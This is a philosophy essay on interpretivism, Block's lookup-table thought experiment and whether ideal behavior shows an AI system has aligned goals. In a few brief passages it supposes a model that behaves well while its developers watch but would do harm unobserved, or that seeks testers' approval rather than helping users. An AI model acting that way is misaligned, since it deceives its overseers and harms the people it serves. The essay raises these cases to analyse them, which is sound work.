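# Lookup-Table Thought Experiments and the Attribution of Aligned Goals from Behavior

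## Reading an AI system's goals from its behavior

Interpretivism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has a goal or belief when the best interpretation of its behavior and circumstances assigns it one, and that there is nothing more to having one. The view covers people and animals, and some of its defenders extend it to machines. An AI system's goal is aligned if pursuing it serves the people whom the system's makers mean it to serve. If a system would behave ideally toward those people in every situation, the best interpretation of it presumably assigns it aligned goals. For an interpretivist, the system therefore has aligned goals, and the view is attractive for AI because nobody needs to find those goals inside the machine.

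A thought experiment from 1981 challenges this reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that answers everything sensibly by looking up stored replies, and most people who hear the description judge that nothing in the machine thinks or wants anything. How much this weakens the argument about AI depends on exactly what the interpretivist claims.

### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), gives the most explicit account of how people read goals from behavior. Its main example is a chess-playing computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent could use the laws of physics to trace the electrical energy through the circuits (the physical stance), which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. The opponent could also follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks (the design stance),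 but Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The remaining option is to work out the best move and predict that the computer will play it, which Dennett calls the intentional stance.

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the procedure in steps. Suppose the opponent has left a knight where the program could take it, but taking it would lead to the program losing a rook.

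1. Assume that the program is rational. Here this means only that its design is optimal for some set of goals under some constraints, such as the rules of chess.
2. Assign it the beliefs it ought to have, given its situation: where the pieces stand, and that capturing the knight leads to the loss of the rook.
3. Assign it the desires it ought to have, given its purpose: to reach checkmate, and for the sake of that to win pieces and keep its own.
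4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that. The program will leave the knight alone.

The intentional stance predicts chess moves only roughly. A typical position has many legal moves, perhaps half a dozen of them reasonable, and the stance often cannot predict which of these a player will choose. It still rules out most of the others. Dennett (1991) estimates in *Real Patterns* that it usually eliminates about ninety percent of the legal moves.

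The beliefs in step 2 have to be more than stored information. Dennett gives the example of a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He may in some sense possess the information in it, but not in a way that helps predict anything he does. Beliefs and desires also have to be attributed together. A chess program that leaves its queen open to capture may have missed the threat, may have found a forced win, or may be trying to lose, and only a longer run of play can show which. When a prediction fails, people normally revise the information or the weighting of goals they attribute to the system before they doubt that it is rational at all.

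The word "ought" in steps 2 and 3 strongly affects which goals an interpreter attributes, and for AI some of that effect is easy to miss. Under Dennett's rules, as Stich (2011) sets them out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, the interpreter assigns a naturally evolved creature the desires it ought to have given its biological needs for food, safety and offspring. An artifact has no such needs, so the interpreter starts from its purpose. For an AI system built to be helpful, the interpreter therefore starts by assuming that it has the goal of being helpful, and drops that assumption only if the system's conduct counts against it. This is harmless when the interpreter has plenty of varied behavior to go on, but when there is little, the result depends heavily on the interpreter's expectations.

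In 1971 Dennett offered this strategy as a method of prediction and declined to say whether the chess computer really has beliefs. In his 1981 paper he turned the method into a theory of what beliefs and desires are, claiming that any system whose behavior the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

An obvious objection to Dennett's theory is that it attributes beliefs and goals to everything. A lectern behaves exactly as it should if it believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that this reading yields no new predictions, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. Another objection is that the theory makes a system's goals depend on the observer. Suppose Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone, without attributing beliefs to anyone. Dennett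 holds that they would still be missing something objective. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market, and physics alone does not group those movements together. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works on a given system is a matter of fact.

### Four accounts of having a goal

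Interpretivism is easy to confuse with three other positions, partly because all of them let people use behavior to find out about minds.

Analytic behaviorism identifies a goal with a set of behavioral dispositions. On this view, to want to stay dry is to be disposed to take an umbrella when it rains, to stand under awnings, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) traces the standard objection to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. Someone who wants to stay dry takes the umbrella only if they also believe that it is raining and that umbrellas keep water off. The list of dispositions therefore either is wrong for many people or has to mention beliefs, which the behaviorist also set out to explain in terms of behavior.

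Interpretivism avoids this problem by assigning all of a system's goals and beliefs together, rather than pairing each goal with its own list of behavioral dispositions. It assigns the goals and beliefs that make the best sense of everything the system does and would do. Like behaviorism, it doesn't depend on how the system works internally. The encyclopedia entry illustrates this with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even though nobody knows what is in Rudolfo's head.

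For a functionalist, a goal is an internal state with a certain causal role. A desire for an outcome is whatever state combines with the belief that an action will bring about that outcome to cause an intention to take the action. The state's material does not matter, just as a hard drive can be plastic or steel. But something in the system has to play the role, and outward behavior alone may not reveal whether anything does.

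Realism about inner representations further requires that the system contain items that represent what it wants or believes, and that these items guide what it does. Jerry Fodor, the best-known advocate of this view, held that these items are sentences in a language of thought. In Dennett's account of the dispute, Fodor would count the pattern we see in people's behavior as real belief only if the same pattern also existed, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. *Belief* reports that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representational picture, and *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), which argues for a rival view, concedes that it is probably the dominant model.

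The positions overlap. Fodor was both a functionalist and a realist, and philosophers often class Dennett as a functionalist too. But the positions differ on a case that Stich takes from Dennett's writings. Mary is a person. Ruth is a robot whose internal processes model Mary's as closely as you like. Sally is a robot that behaves like Ruth, apart from delays and slips, but uses a quite different computational strategy. For an interpretivist, all three have the same beliefs and desires, because the same attributions predict their behavior equally well. A functionalist would have to look at Sally's program before agreeing, and a realist would have to find the representations.

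The leading interpretivists also disagree about the role of language in attributing beliefs and desires, which matters a good deal for AI. Donald Davidson started from speech. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language must work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the sentences together, because neither can be learned without the other. David Lewis put beliefs and desires first and meanings second, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. Dennett requires no language and applies the intentional stance to clams and thermostats.

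Davidson and Dennett also differ on what happens when two interpretations fit equally well. Davidson compared such interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for a single temperature. Dennett thinks the conflict can be real. On his view, two interpreters might do equally well for years and still disagree about whether a woman named Ella will kill herself, and no deeper fact about her beliefs would make one of them right.

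The relevant disagreement is about which facts the interpreter may use. Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter every physical fact about the subject, an imagined man called Karl, including which events in him cause which others. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that the best scheme of interpretation for Karl's kind is "ipso facto correct", a strongly interpretivist claim, but also that the belief which governs behavior is in the head and depends on brain states and their causal roles. On this view, two systems could behave alike but have different goals, because the interpreter also considers the causes inside them. Lewis can therefore grant that a machine behaves perfectly and deny that it wants anything. Dennett's version of interpretivism leaves much less room for that answer.

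### The sufficiency claim

Interpretivism in Dennett's form says that a system has a goal if, and only if, the best reading of its behavior assigns it that goal. The "if" half is the sufficiency claim:

> For any system S and any goal G, if the best interpretation of S's actual and potential behavior, in its circumstances, assigns G to S, then S has G.

Potential behavior means what the system would do if it received different inputs. Because the condition covers potential behavior, an AI system that behaves well while its developers watch but would do harm if they stopped does not meet it.

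The "only if" half is the converse, that if S has G, then the best interpretation assigns G to S. Possible counterexamples are minds whose behavior reveals little about their attitudes. *Belief* mentions someone recently paralyzed, and a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but never says so. A machine with perfect conduct but no goals can count only against the sufficiency claim, because the "only if" half is about systems that have goals. An interpretivist who gave up sufficiency could still hold that nothing has a goal unless its behavior fits, and could add a requirement about what goes on inside. That would be a considerable retreat, though, because having a goal would no longer consist in behaving the right way.

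"Consists in" is a stronger relation than "is evidence for", and people easily confuse the two. In Dennett's contrast, a strong realist thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can guess quite reliably from outside, while an interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent. Symptoms are evidence of a virus, so if a patient has every symptom but no virus, doctors conclude that the symptoms misled them this once and keep using them for diagnosis. But if someone dresses and moves with style on every occasion, and would on any other, no further inner fact could show that they lack style.

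A single convincing case of perfect behavior without goals would therefore refute the claim that goals consist in behavior. It would barely weaken the claim that behavior is good evidence of goals, provided that such cases are rare or never occur. But someone who falls back on the evidential claim has to explain why good conduct and good goals go together. Symptoms are good evidence of a virus because viruses cause them, and good conduct is evidence of good goals only if there is some comparable reason. Dennett's *True Believers* offers the start of one, arguing that rich and versatile behavior severely constrains the internal constitution of the system that produces it, so that in practice a true believer will not be hollow. But this is a further thesis about how systems work and is not part of the definition of a believer.

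### From test results to new situations

Developers judge AI models mostly by their behavior on tests, then release them into situations that nobody chose. Test results alone cover only the situations tested, but attributing a goal to a model could help developers predict its behavior in others. A chess player who assumes that a program wants checkmate can predict its move in a position that has never come up before. Similarly, a developer who could attribute to a model the goal of helping its users would have some idea of what it will do in a case that no tester thought of. But if the attribution is only a summary of past good conduct, it gives the developer no reason to expect that conduct to continue.

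Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an AI Alignment Forum post that recommends Dennett's account as the way to think about agency in AI. Shah wrote that arguments about AI risk concern how a system will behave in circumstances nobody has seen. If being an agent just means being predictable by the intentional strategy, that strategy has worked in the circumstances observed so far, but none of those involved human extinction. Shah argued that expecting it to keep working in circumstances that do requires something else, such as details of the mechanism, extrapolation from empirical trends, or an analysis of which solutions a training process tends to favor. Shah was questioning predictions of catastrophe, but the objection applies equally to predictions of good behavior.

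jbkjr replied that one can require the intentional model of a system to hold up in new circumstances as well as old ones. A model that does so will probably have to mirror the causes that actually produce the behavior, and building it takes further assumptions about the system's architecture. In jbkjr's view these assumptions supplement the intentional stance and do not replace it as an account of what an agent is. Shah agreed with all of this.

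Shah's objection does not refute the sufficiency claim, because the claim concerns everything a system would do and the objection concerns only the small part that anyone has seen. A model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is to win its testers' approval might give the same answers on every test. For an interpretivist, there may still be a fact about which goal the model has, determined by its behavior in the untested cases, but the developer has to decide before those cases arrive. By jbkjr's own account, the way to do better than guess is to learn something about the mechanism, so even a convinced interpretivist may have to look inside a model to find out its goals.

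## Block's lookup-table machine

If interpretivism is right, someone who knew everything a model would do in any situation could learn nothing more about its goals by studying its mechanism. Block attacks this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), although he writes about intelligence rather than goals and his official target is behaviorism. He argues that a machine could reply sensibly to everything anyone says to it, and to everything anyone might have said instead, without being intelligent. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason, so even a dull person counts.

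### A stronger Turing test

Block's argument starts from the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in other rooms for a fixed time, say an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block argues against defining intelligence as passing this test, but he first repairs what he considers the definition's obvious faults.

One fault of the Turing test is that a machine can pass it by luck. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) gives the example of a machine that presses keys at random and has a minute chance of typing an hour of plausible conversation. Block therefore replaces passing the test with a disposition to pass it, which the lucky machine lacks.

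Another fault of the Turing test is that its result depends on the judge. An expert might recognize an intelligent machine by its machine-like style and fail it. Other judges are too lenient. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which in one version imitates a psychiatrist, looks for key words such as "father" and returns a canned line for each. Weizenbaum's secretary asked to talk to it in private, and Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), reports that five of ten judges took a version of it for a human at a contest in Boston in 1991. The 1981 paper drops the judge and requires instead that the replies be "sensible". Block doubts that anyone can define "sensible" without presupposing intelligence, but grants the behaviorist such a definition for the sake of argument. The replies must also be sensible for any sequence of inputs, "whatever they may be", so the result doesn't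 depend on which questions someone happened to ask.

The last repair replaces the disposition with a capacity, in order to deal with three older objections to behaviorism:

- **Paralysis.** A paralyzed person, or a brain kept alive in a vat, can be in pain without any disposition to show it.
- **Perfect actors.** Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-super-spartans" who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. One can equally imagine people who feel no pain and always act as if they did.
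- **Interacting mental states.** This is Chisholm's objection that what a desire leads someone to do depends on their beliefs. Block credits it to Peter Geach as well.

Block argues that none of these shows that the right behavior is insufficient for intelligence. A person who feels no pain but has an overwhelming desire to seem in pain could behave in all the right ways. But someone who lacked intelligence could not converse intelligently just by having an overwhelming desire to seem intelligent, because keeping up the pretense against every possible question would seem to require intelligence. Shieber compares this with fluency in Italian, saying it is silly to claim that someone who has just talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian is faking it.

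The objections show that an intelligent being that is paralyzed or has decided to play dumb may lack the disposition, but it would still have the capacity. A disposition consists of facts of the form "if input *i* arrives, output *o* follows", while a capacity consists of facts of the form "if the system is in internal state *s* and input *i* arrives, output *o* follows". The state *s* might include working muscles or a willingness to cooperate. A strict behaviorist may not want to mention internal states, but Block allows them because he aims to refute even this more generous version of behaviorism.

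Block calls the resulting view the neo-Turing Test conception. On this view, intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs, so the capacity is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Block's machine is meant to refute the sufficiency claim, which has the same form as the interpretivist's.

### How the machine works

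Anything two people can type to each other in an hour is a string of limited length over a limited set of characters, so the number of possible strings is finite. Block imagines a very large and clever team that goes through these strings and keeps every one that reads as a conversation in which the second party makes sense. The standard is loose enough that nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the first party, the judge, asks for it. The team records the surviving strings on tape for the machine to use.

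1. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
2. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random, and types its fourth sentence.
3. The machine goes on in this way until the hour is up.

The search always succeeds, because the team kept every sensible string and there is some sensible reply to whatever the judge types.

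In a second version, the programmers build a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening, then one to each thing the judge could type next, and so on, so every conversation is a path through the tree. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine a particular person giving them. In the 1981 paper, that person is Block's Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions. Block later calls her Aunt Bubbles and gives sample replies. If the judge asks for an explanation of general relativity, she says to ask her nephew, the professor. If the judge types a row of x's and y's, she says her nephew warned her about weird messages.

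The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, shows that such a tree is equivalent to a table with one stored reply for each state of the conversation. The table's keys can omit the machine's own earlier replies because the tree has only one reply at each point, so the judge's messages determine what those replies were.

A small case shows how such a table grows. Suppose that the judge can type only 10 different messages and the conversation lasts 3 turns. The table needs 10 replies for the first turn. For the second it needs one for each pair of messages, which makes 100, and for the third one for each sequence of three, which makes 1,000. That is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 entries. With *k* possible messages and *n* turns, the number of entries is

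*k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ = *k*(*k*ⁿ − 1)/(*k* − 1), for *k* greater than 1.

A fourth turn brings the small table to 11,110 entries, and each further turn makes it about ten times larger. The list of strings is much longer than the table because it contains every sensible reply instead of one. With five sensible replies at each point, the three-turn list would hold 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 conversations. For an hour of ordinary English, even the tree would be too big to exist.

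The table handles context because its keys are whole histories. Suppose one of the judge's ten messages is "What did I just ask you?" It comes last in 111 of the 1,110 keys: one on the first turn, ten on the second and a hundred on the third. Each of these entries has its own reply, so the machine answers correctly every time just by finding the matching key. The programmers can handle timing in the same way. McDermott has them store a time for each character, so that Aunt Bertha takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

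Block also extends the idea beyond conversation. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like movie cameras, sending their brains a series of pictures made of black and white dots. This is no reason to deny that they are intelligent. There are only finitely many such pictures, and so only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. If an intelligent being's other senses were also this coarse, programmers could in principle list everything that might ever happen to it and store a response to each case in a robot. The robot would then behave in every possible situation just as the being would. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson (2007) describe a version in which a chip stores the response of a man called Jones to every input he could receive over 150 years.

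Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call this robot Blockhead, and many philosophers now use that name for the original machine too. The name does not appear in the 1981 paper. Block traces it to a 1993 publication by Jackson but has since used it himself, referring to "my blockhead example" in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. According to McDermott, the computer scientist John McCarthy mentioned the idea of such a machine in passing in 1956, and Block used a slightly different version in 1978 to make another point.

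### From the machine to psychologism

Psychologism is the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Block's argument for it runs roughly as follows.

1. According to the neo-Turing Test conception, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to every sequence of inputs is intelligent.
2. The lookup-table machine is possible.
3. The machine has that capacity.
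4. The machine is not intelligent.
5. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and the neo-Turing Test conception is false.
6. An intelligent being could have the same actual and potential behavior as such a machine.
7. The relevant difference between the two would then lie in the processing that leads from inputs to responses.
8. So whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

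Shieber, who defends the Turing test, accepts the argument as far as step 5. For step 2, the machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviorists offered their view as an analysis of the concept of intelligence. Step 3 holds because the programmers never hear the judge's questions, so the machine, unlike a two-way radio, produces its replies without outside help during the conversation.

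The argument depends mostly on step 4. In the 1981 paper Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and relies on readers to agree once they know how it works. McDermott thinks this verdict is too hasty, but concedes that almost everyone who hears the argument accepts its conclusion. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson defend the verdict by comparing the machine with familiar cases. Someone who can give square roots only by looking them up in a printed table, they argue, does not fully understand what a square root is, and the machine is like that about everything.

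The comparison helps, but a person who relies on a printed table will soon meet a question they can't answer, such as what a square root is or why the method works. The machine can answer those questions well too. In ordinary life, people discover that someone doesn't understand by finding such a question. There is none for the machine within the time its table covers, so we can judge whether it understands only from what we know about how it works inside.

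Step 6 needs an addition to the original story because, as Block admits, a machine that always replies sensibly need not reply exactly as any real person would. The programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out precisely what she would say to each input. The machine's behavior would then match hers, and she is intelligent.

Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) rejects step 7. Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but holds that its linguistic behavior shows this, rather than the nature of its internal processes. A behaviorist could welcome this view, but it seems to require some difference between the machine's linguistic behavior and Aunt Bertha's, and the amended story is designed to leave none.

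Steps 6 to 8 matter to interpretivists because they challenge more than behaviorism. Block points out that the machine also counts against the weaker claim that two systems cannot differ mentally unless they differ in their behavior or behavioral dispositions. Many philosophers who reject behaviorism accept this claim, and Block names Davidson as one. Citing the story of Mary, Ruth and Sally, Block says in a footnote to the 1981 paper that Dennett comes close to accepting a behaviorist analysis of intelligence while rejecting behaviorist theories of belief and desire. Someone who holds that Sally must have the same beliefs as Mary because she behaves like Mary, whatever her program, has to say whether she still does if her program is a lookup table.

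### Martians and the missing "richness"

Psychologism can sound like a prejudice in favor of brains like ours, which Block thinks is partly why philosophers reject it. Suppose we meet Martians who behave just as people do, but whose minds work quite differently, as if an engineer had made a different choice at every stage of the design. For example, one mind might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another first translates them into an artificial language that displays their logical form. The translation takes extra work but allows simpler rules of inference. It would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent.

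Psychologism does not lead to that conclusion, because it requires only that at least one kind of processing be unable to produce intelligent behavior. The lookup-table machine is supposed to be an example of such processing. In the interview with Carroll, Block similarly says that we can rule out a mere lookup table as the basis of consciousness, even though we may not know which internal processes are responsible for it.

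Block says the Martians have a "richness" of information processing that the machine lacks, which perhaps has something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. Block wishes it were possible to say more, but does not think the argument needs it, since one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive without having a better one. This is a fair defense of step 5, but it helps less with cases between the Martians and the machine, because without an account of richness nobody can say how much of it a system needs.

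Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue that a thinker's later thoughts depend on the content of earlier ones in rich and complex ways, and that the machine lacks this dependence. What someone believes on Tuesday depends on what they believed on Monday, what has happened to them since, and what they have worked out in between. In the machine, the earlier part of a conversation determines only which entry comes next. In the toy table, for example, the judge's first two messages determine which group of ten third-turn replies the machine will search, but those replies were already there before the conversation began.

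Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson regard this requirement as part of the ordinary idea of belief, so they think a functionalist can accept Block's verdict and the machine refutes only those who look only at inputs and outputs. Their proposal is more definite than richness, but causal dependence of this sort is not enough for intelligence. Nobody in this debate thinks ELIZA is intelligent, yet its later behavior depends on the content of what came before. It stores some of what its user types, such as a remark about a boyfriend, and uses it in a later reply.

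### Programmers, definitions and human brains

Block remarks that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers. He argues that this would not be true of every intelligent machine. If engineers ever build one, they will presumably give it ways to learn and solve problems, and what it does with them will be its own achievement, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it. But if the lookup-table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

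Block holds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the same table had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers at all, because its processing would be just as elementary. The programmers explain why the replies look intelligent, but Block's reason for calling the machine unintelligent doesn't depend on them. An interpretivist therefore cannot answer him simply by supplying a table with a different history.

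Another objection is that people ordinarily judge intelligence by what a system can do, so Block changes the word's meaning by adding a condition about the system's insides. Block replies that the ordinary concept already allows performance to mislead, as when an apparently brilliant chess player turns out to be copying someone else's moves. Block also appeals to Putnam's account of words for natural kinds, on which something can fit the usual description of a kind and still not belong to it. Iron pyrite can look just like gold, and a chemist who says it isn't gold has not redefined the word.

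Block is unsure what would follow if humans turned out to work like the machine. The word "intelligence" may refer to whatever processing goes on in humans, in which case Block would have to admit that the machine would be intelligent. Block can admit this and still hold that the machine is not in fact intelligent, just as an atheist can admit that God would exist if the atheist turned out to be God. In a footnote, however, Block leans toward the view that the word carries a minimal requirement that string-searching fails to meet, so it would not apply to human processing either if humans were string-searchers.

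On the first answer, the argument depends on the empirical claim that people do not produce their replies by searching a store of recorded conversations. Block finds this easy to accept. When a reader thinks of an objection to the paper, presumably nobody had recorded both the paper's words and the objection in advance and put them in the reader's brain. Block also thought that experiments in cognitive psychology, though still crude in 1981, provided overwhelming evidence against the idea.

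## A table with perfect conduct and no goals

Block's machine only has to reply sensibly, which a con artist can also do, so a table that bears on aligned goals needs better entries. Suppose the programmers imagine a wise and kind adviser and store the ideal reply she would give to every possible conversation history. If a user writes that he is about to borrow $10,000 at 40 percent a year to lend to his brother, she would point out that the first year's interest will be $4,000 and ask what the brother needs the money for, so the table stores that reply. If he then admits that the brother gambles, the entry for that longer history is the reply she would give knowing this. The adviser acts only by typing, so the table covers everything she might do.

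This table gives an argument against interpretivism in four lines:

1. The table behaves ideally in every situation.
2. Interpretivism says that such behavior suffices for aligned goals.
3. The table has no goals.
4. So interpretivism is false.

### From intelligence to goals

Line 3 goes further than Block's main conclusion that the machine lacks thought or reason. A creature could presumably lack reason and still want things, as a newborn baby wants milk. Block says in a footnote that the machine has no mental states at all, but he gives no separate argument for this.

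One way to support line 3 is to define a goal. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of such states. The adviser's table contains sentences about good outcomes, such as the user staying out of debt, but nothing in it compares a possible reply with those outcomes before the reply is sent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Smallville, a simulated town whose characters use a language model to plan their days. One character's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program fed this goal into the planning step along with recent events, and the character invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an interpretivist should credit the character with the goal, because little else unifies all those conversations.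 The goal is also written in the program, where it affects the character's plans. A lookup table could reproduce every one of the character's moves, and the interpretivist would have the same reason to attribute the goal, but nothing in the table would affect those moves as the written goal affects the character's plans.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes testing for goals in a system's behavior from testing for them in its internal states. The two kinds of test would give opposite results for the table. An interpretivist will fairly object that internal tests assume an account of goals that interpretivism rejects. But line 3 doesn't depend on any such account, since people with no theory of goals also tend to judge that nothing in the table wants anything.

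An interpretivist who wants to avoid line 4 could reject line 1 by arguing that the table's good conduct is narrower than it looks. They could also reject line 3 and accept that the table has goals, or deny that a merely possible machine matters to a theory about actual minds.

The remaining option is to reject line 2 by denying that interpretivism claims so much. Following the philosopher William Child, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish pure interpretivism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, from a supplemented version, which also requires certain background conditions. Dennett's condition is that attributing beliefs must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. This excludes thermometers, but the table seems to meet it, because asking what a kind adviser would say is a far easier way to predict the replies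 than tracing the machine's wiring. A condition strong enough to exclude the table would probably have to concern its insides or its past. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, allows for this by letting an ideal interpreter know any inner facts that would defeat the attribution of beliefs, such as that the subject is a hollow shell controlled from Mars. But this route requires inspecting a machine's insides before crediting it with aligned goals, and interpretivism was attractive for AI largely because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

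### Actors who only seem kind

The table may seem unnecessary for questions about goals. Block holds that perfect actors already refute behaviorist analyses of desire, and he needed a lookup table only because nobody could fake intelligence perfectly. Kindness is much easier to fake, and if an actor can behave kindly from other motives, behavior does not seem to be enough for aligned goals.

Interpretivists have an answer that behaviorists lack, because they assign beliefs and desires together. An adviser might be kind to her clients only because her firm pays a bonus for satisfied ones. An interpreter who looks only at her advice may conclude that she wants the clients to do well. But the interpretation also has to cover what she would do if she learned that the firm had canceled the bonus, so a better interpretation is that she wants money and believes kindness will bring it. Since her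 potential behavior is not ideal, the sufficiency claim does not imply that she has aligned goals.

An actor who is more determined to deceive is harder to interpret. *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* (Cameron, 2013), a doctoral thesis that defends interpretivism, describes a drinker called Alex who insists that she bought the last round, knowing that she didn't. Even if nothing she ever does gives her away, the interpreter can ask what she would say under the best possible tests, for example if someone convinced her that her health and happiness depended on complete honesty. This fails if Alex gives infinite weight to hiding the truth. In that case, Cameron considers situations in which Alex changes her mind about what matters to her and confesses.

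That fallback relies on sincerity, which is a mental state, so Cameron concedes that an interpretivist who hopes to analyze minds entirely in terms of interpretation cannot use it without circularity. It also goes beyond ordinary input counterfactuals, since the imagined situation changes Alex's priorities as well as what she sees and hears. An interpretivist who allows only different inputs would have to say that a motive no input could ever bring out is not a real motive. That is harder to believe, though Alex's friends might never have a practical reason to care.

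Neither answer applies to the table. The actor has motives, and the interpretivist replies that a better interpretation will find them. But people who deny that the table has kind goals do not suspect it of having selfish ones. Cancelling a bonus would not change its replies, and asking what it would say if it became sincere makes no sense unless it already has a mind. According to Block, a perfect actor's behavior comes from a different group of mental states, while his machine has no such group.

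The interpretation that the table has kind goals fits its behavior better than it would fit any real adviser's, since a real adviser would sometimes be tired or careless. The table therefore tests the sufficiency claim more directly than the actor does, because the interpretivist cannot reply that some other set of beliefs and desires fits better.

### Three identical tables

Suppose that Clara, a sincere adviser with an extremely long life, compiles the table herself because she wants her clients to do well. Irene despises those clients and hopes to win their trust so that she can steal their savings. She imitates Clara so exactly that her table has the same entry for every history. A third table, also identical, comes into existence by chance. The three machines now stand in identical rooms and answer identical clients. There are at least three views about what goals they have:

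| View | Clara's table | Irene's table | Chance table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior settles a system's goals | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| A table inherits its author's goals | Aligned | Hostile | None |
| Looking up replies cannot give a system goals | None | None | None |

An interpretivist who judges by behavior must say that all three have aligned goals. Byrne argues that an ideal interpreter would interpret two subjects differently only if they or their environments differed physically. Here the only differences are in the past. Calling the matter indeterminate does not separate Clara's table from Irene's. Byrne says that if the facts leave open what a subject believes, the interpreter must treat its physical duplicate as indeterminate in the same way.

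Under Dennett's rules, an interpreter would not attribute a hostile goal to the table, even though Irene built it to prepare for a theft. The interpreter of an artifact starts by assuming that it serves the purpose it was built for, but gives up that assumption if the artifact's conduct counts against it, as every entry in Irene's table does. A hostile goal that no message could bring out would also predict nothing, which was Dennett's complaint about the lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is. An interpreter who knew what Irene herself did besides write entries could still discover what she was planning.

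If tables inherit their authors' goals, those goals are useless for predicting what the tables will say. A client who learned that he was talking to Irene's table would have no reason to expect different answers. The view has some appeal, because stored answers this good are normally evidence of an intelligent source, but it is incompatible with the view that a system's goals are whatever best makes sense of its behavior.

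The chance table is the hardest case for an interpretivist, because nobody meant anything by its sentences. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the example of word-shapes that the wind makes in sand, which may look meaningful but are not. If the chance table's advice is like that, the table can hardly want anyone to follow it. The interpretivist can reply that the table, unlike the sand, answers follow-up questions. It would explain its advice, correct a misunderstanding and notice if the client had changed the subject, and for an interpretivist these abilities make its words meaningful.

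Davidson would have resisted this reply. He imagined lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and accidentally producing an exact replica of himself, and he denied that this "swampman" would have thoughts, because it had never encountered the things it seemed to talk about. Child suggests the same objection to Block's machine, but Cameron points out that a machine with programmers is connected to those things through its programmers. The objection therefore counts most clearly against the chance table, and even there it may stop applying after the table has spent years with clients, because its replies would then depend on its encounters with them. A causal connection also would not distinguish Clara's table from Irene's. Both authors know what loans and brothers are, so the connection might explain why their tables' advice is about loans and brothers, but it would not show whether either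 table wants the client to do well.

Block's verdict is the same for all three tables, because it depends on the processing and not on who wrote the entries. The example therefore cannot show whether all three have aligned goals or none does. But it does raise a difficulty for anyone inclined to trust Clara's table and distrust Irene's, because that preference is about who wrote the tables, and acting on it would make no difference to any client.

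### Borrowed performances

Block and others describe several more cases in which people usually judge that an impressive performance does not reveal the mind it seems to. An interpretivist can explain some of these cases without revising interpretivism.

The two-way radio case differs from the table in when the adviser does her thinking. With Clara at the other end, the radio gives the same kind of advice as her table, but she has to hear each question before she can answer it. If she falls asleep, the radio goes silent, whereas her table would keep giving answers long after her death. The interpretivist can say that the replies heard over the radio are Clara's behavior and not the radio's.

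In the chess example, the go-between is a person. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters are effectively playing each other, so Jones either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. Block reports being told that the story is true. Jones's play can reflect a grandmaster's goals as well as their intelligence. When Jones launches an attack on a king, the plan is a grandmaster's, while Jones may want to look like a genius. An interpretivist can discover this by considering what Jones would do if one grandmaster left the room.

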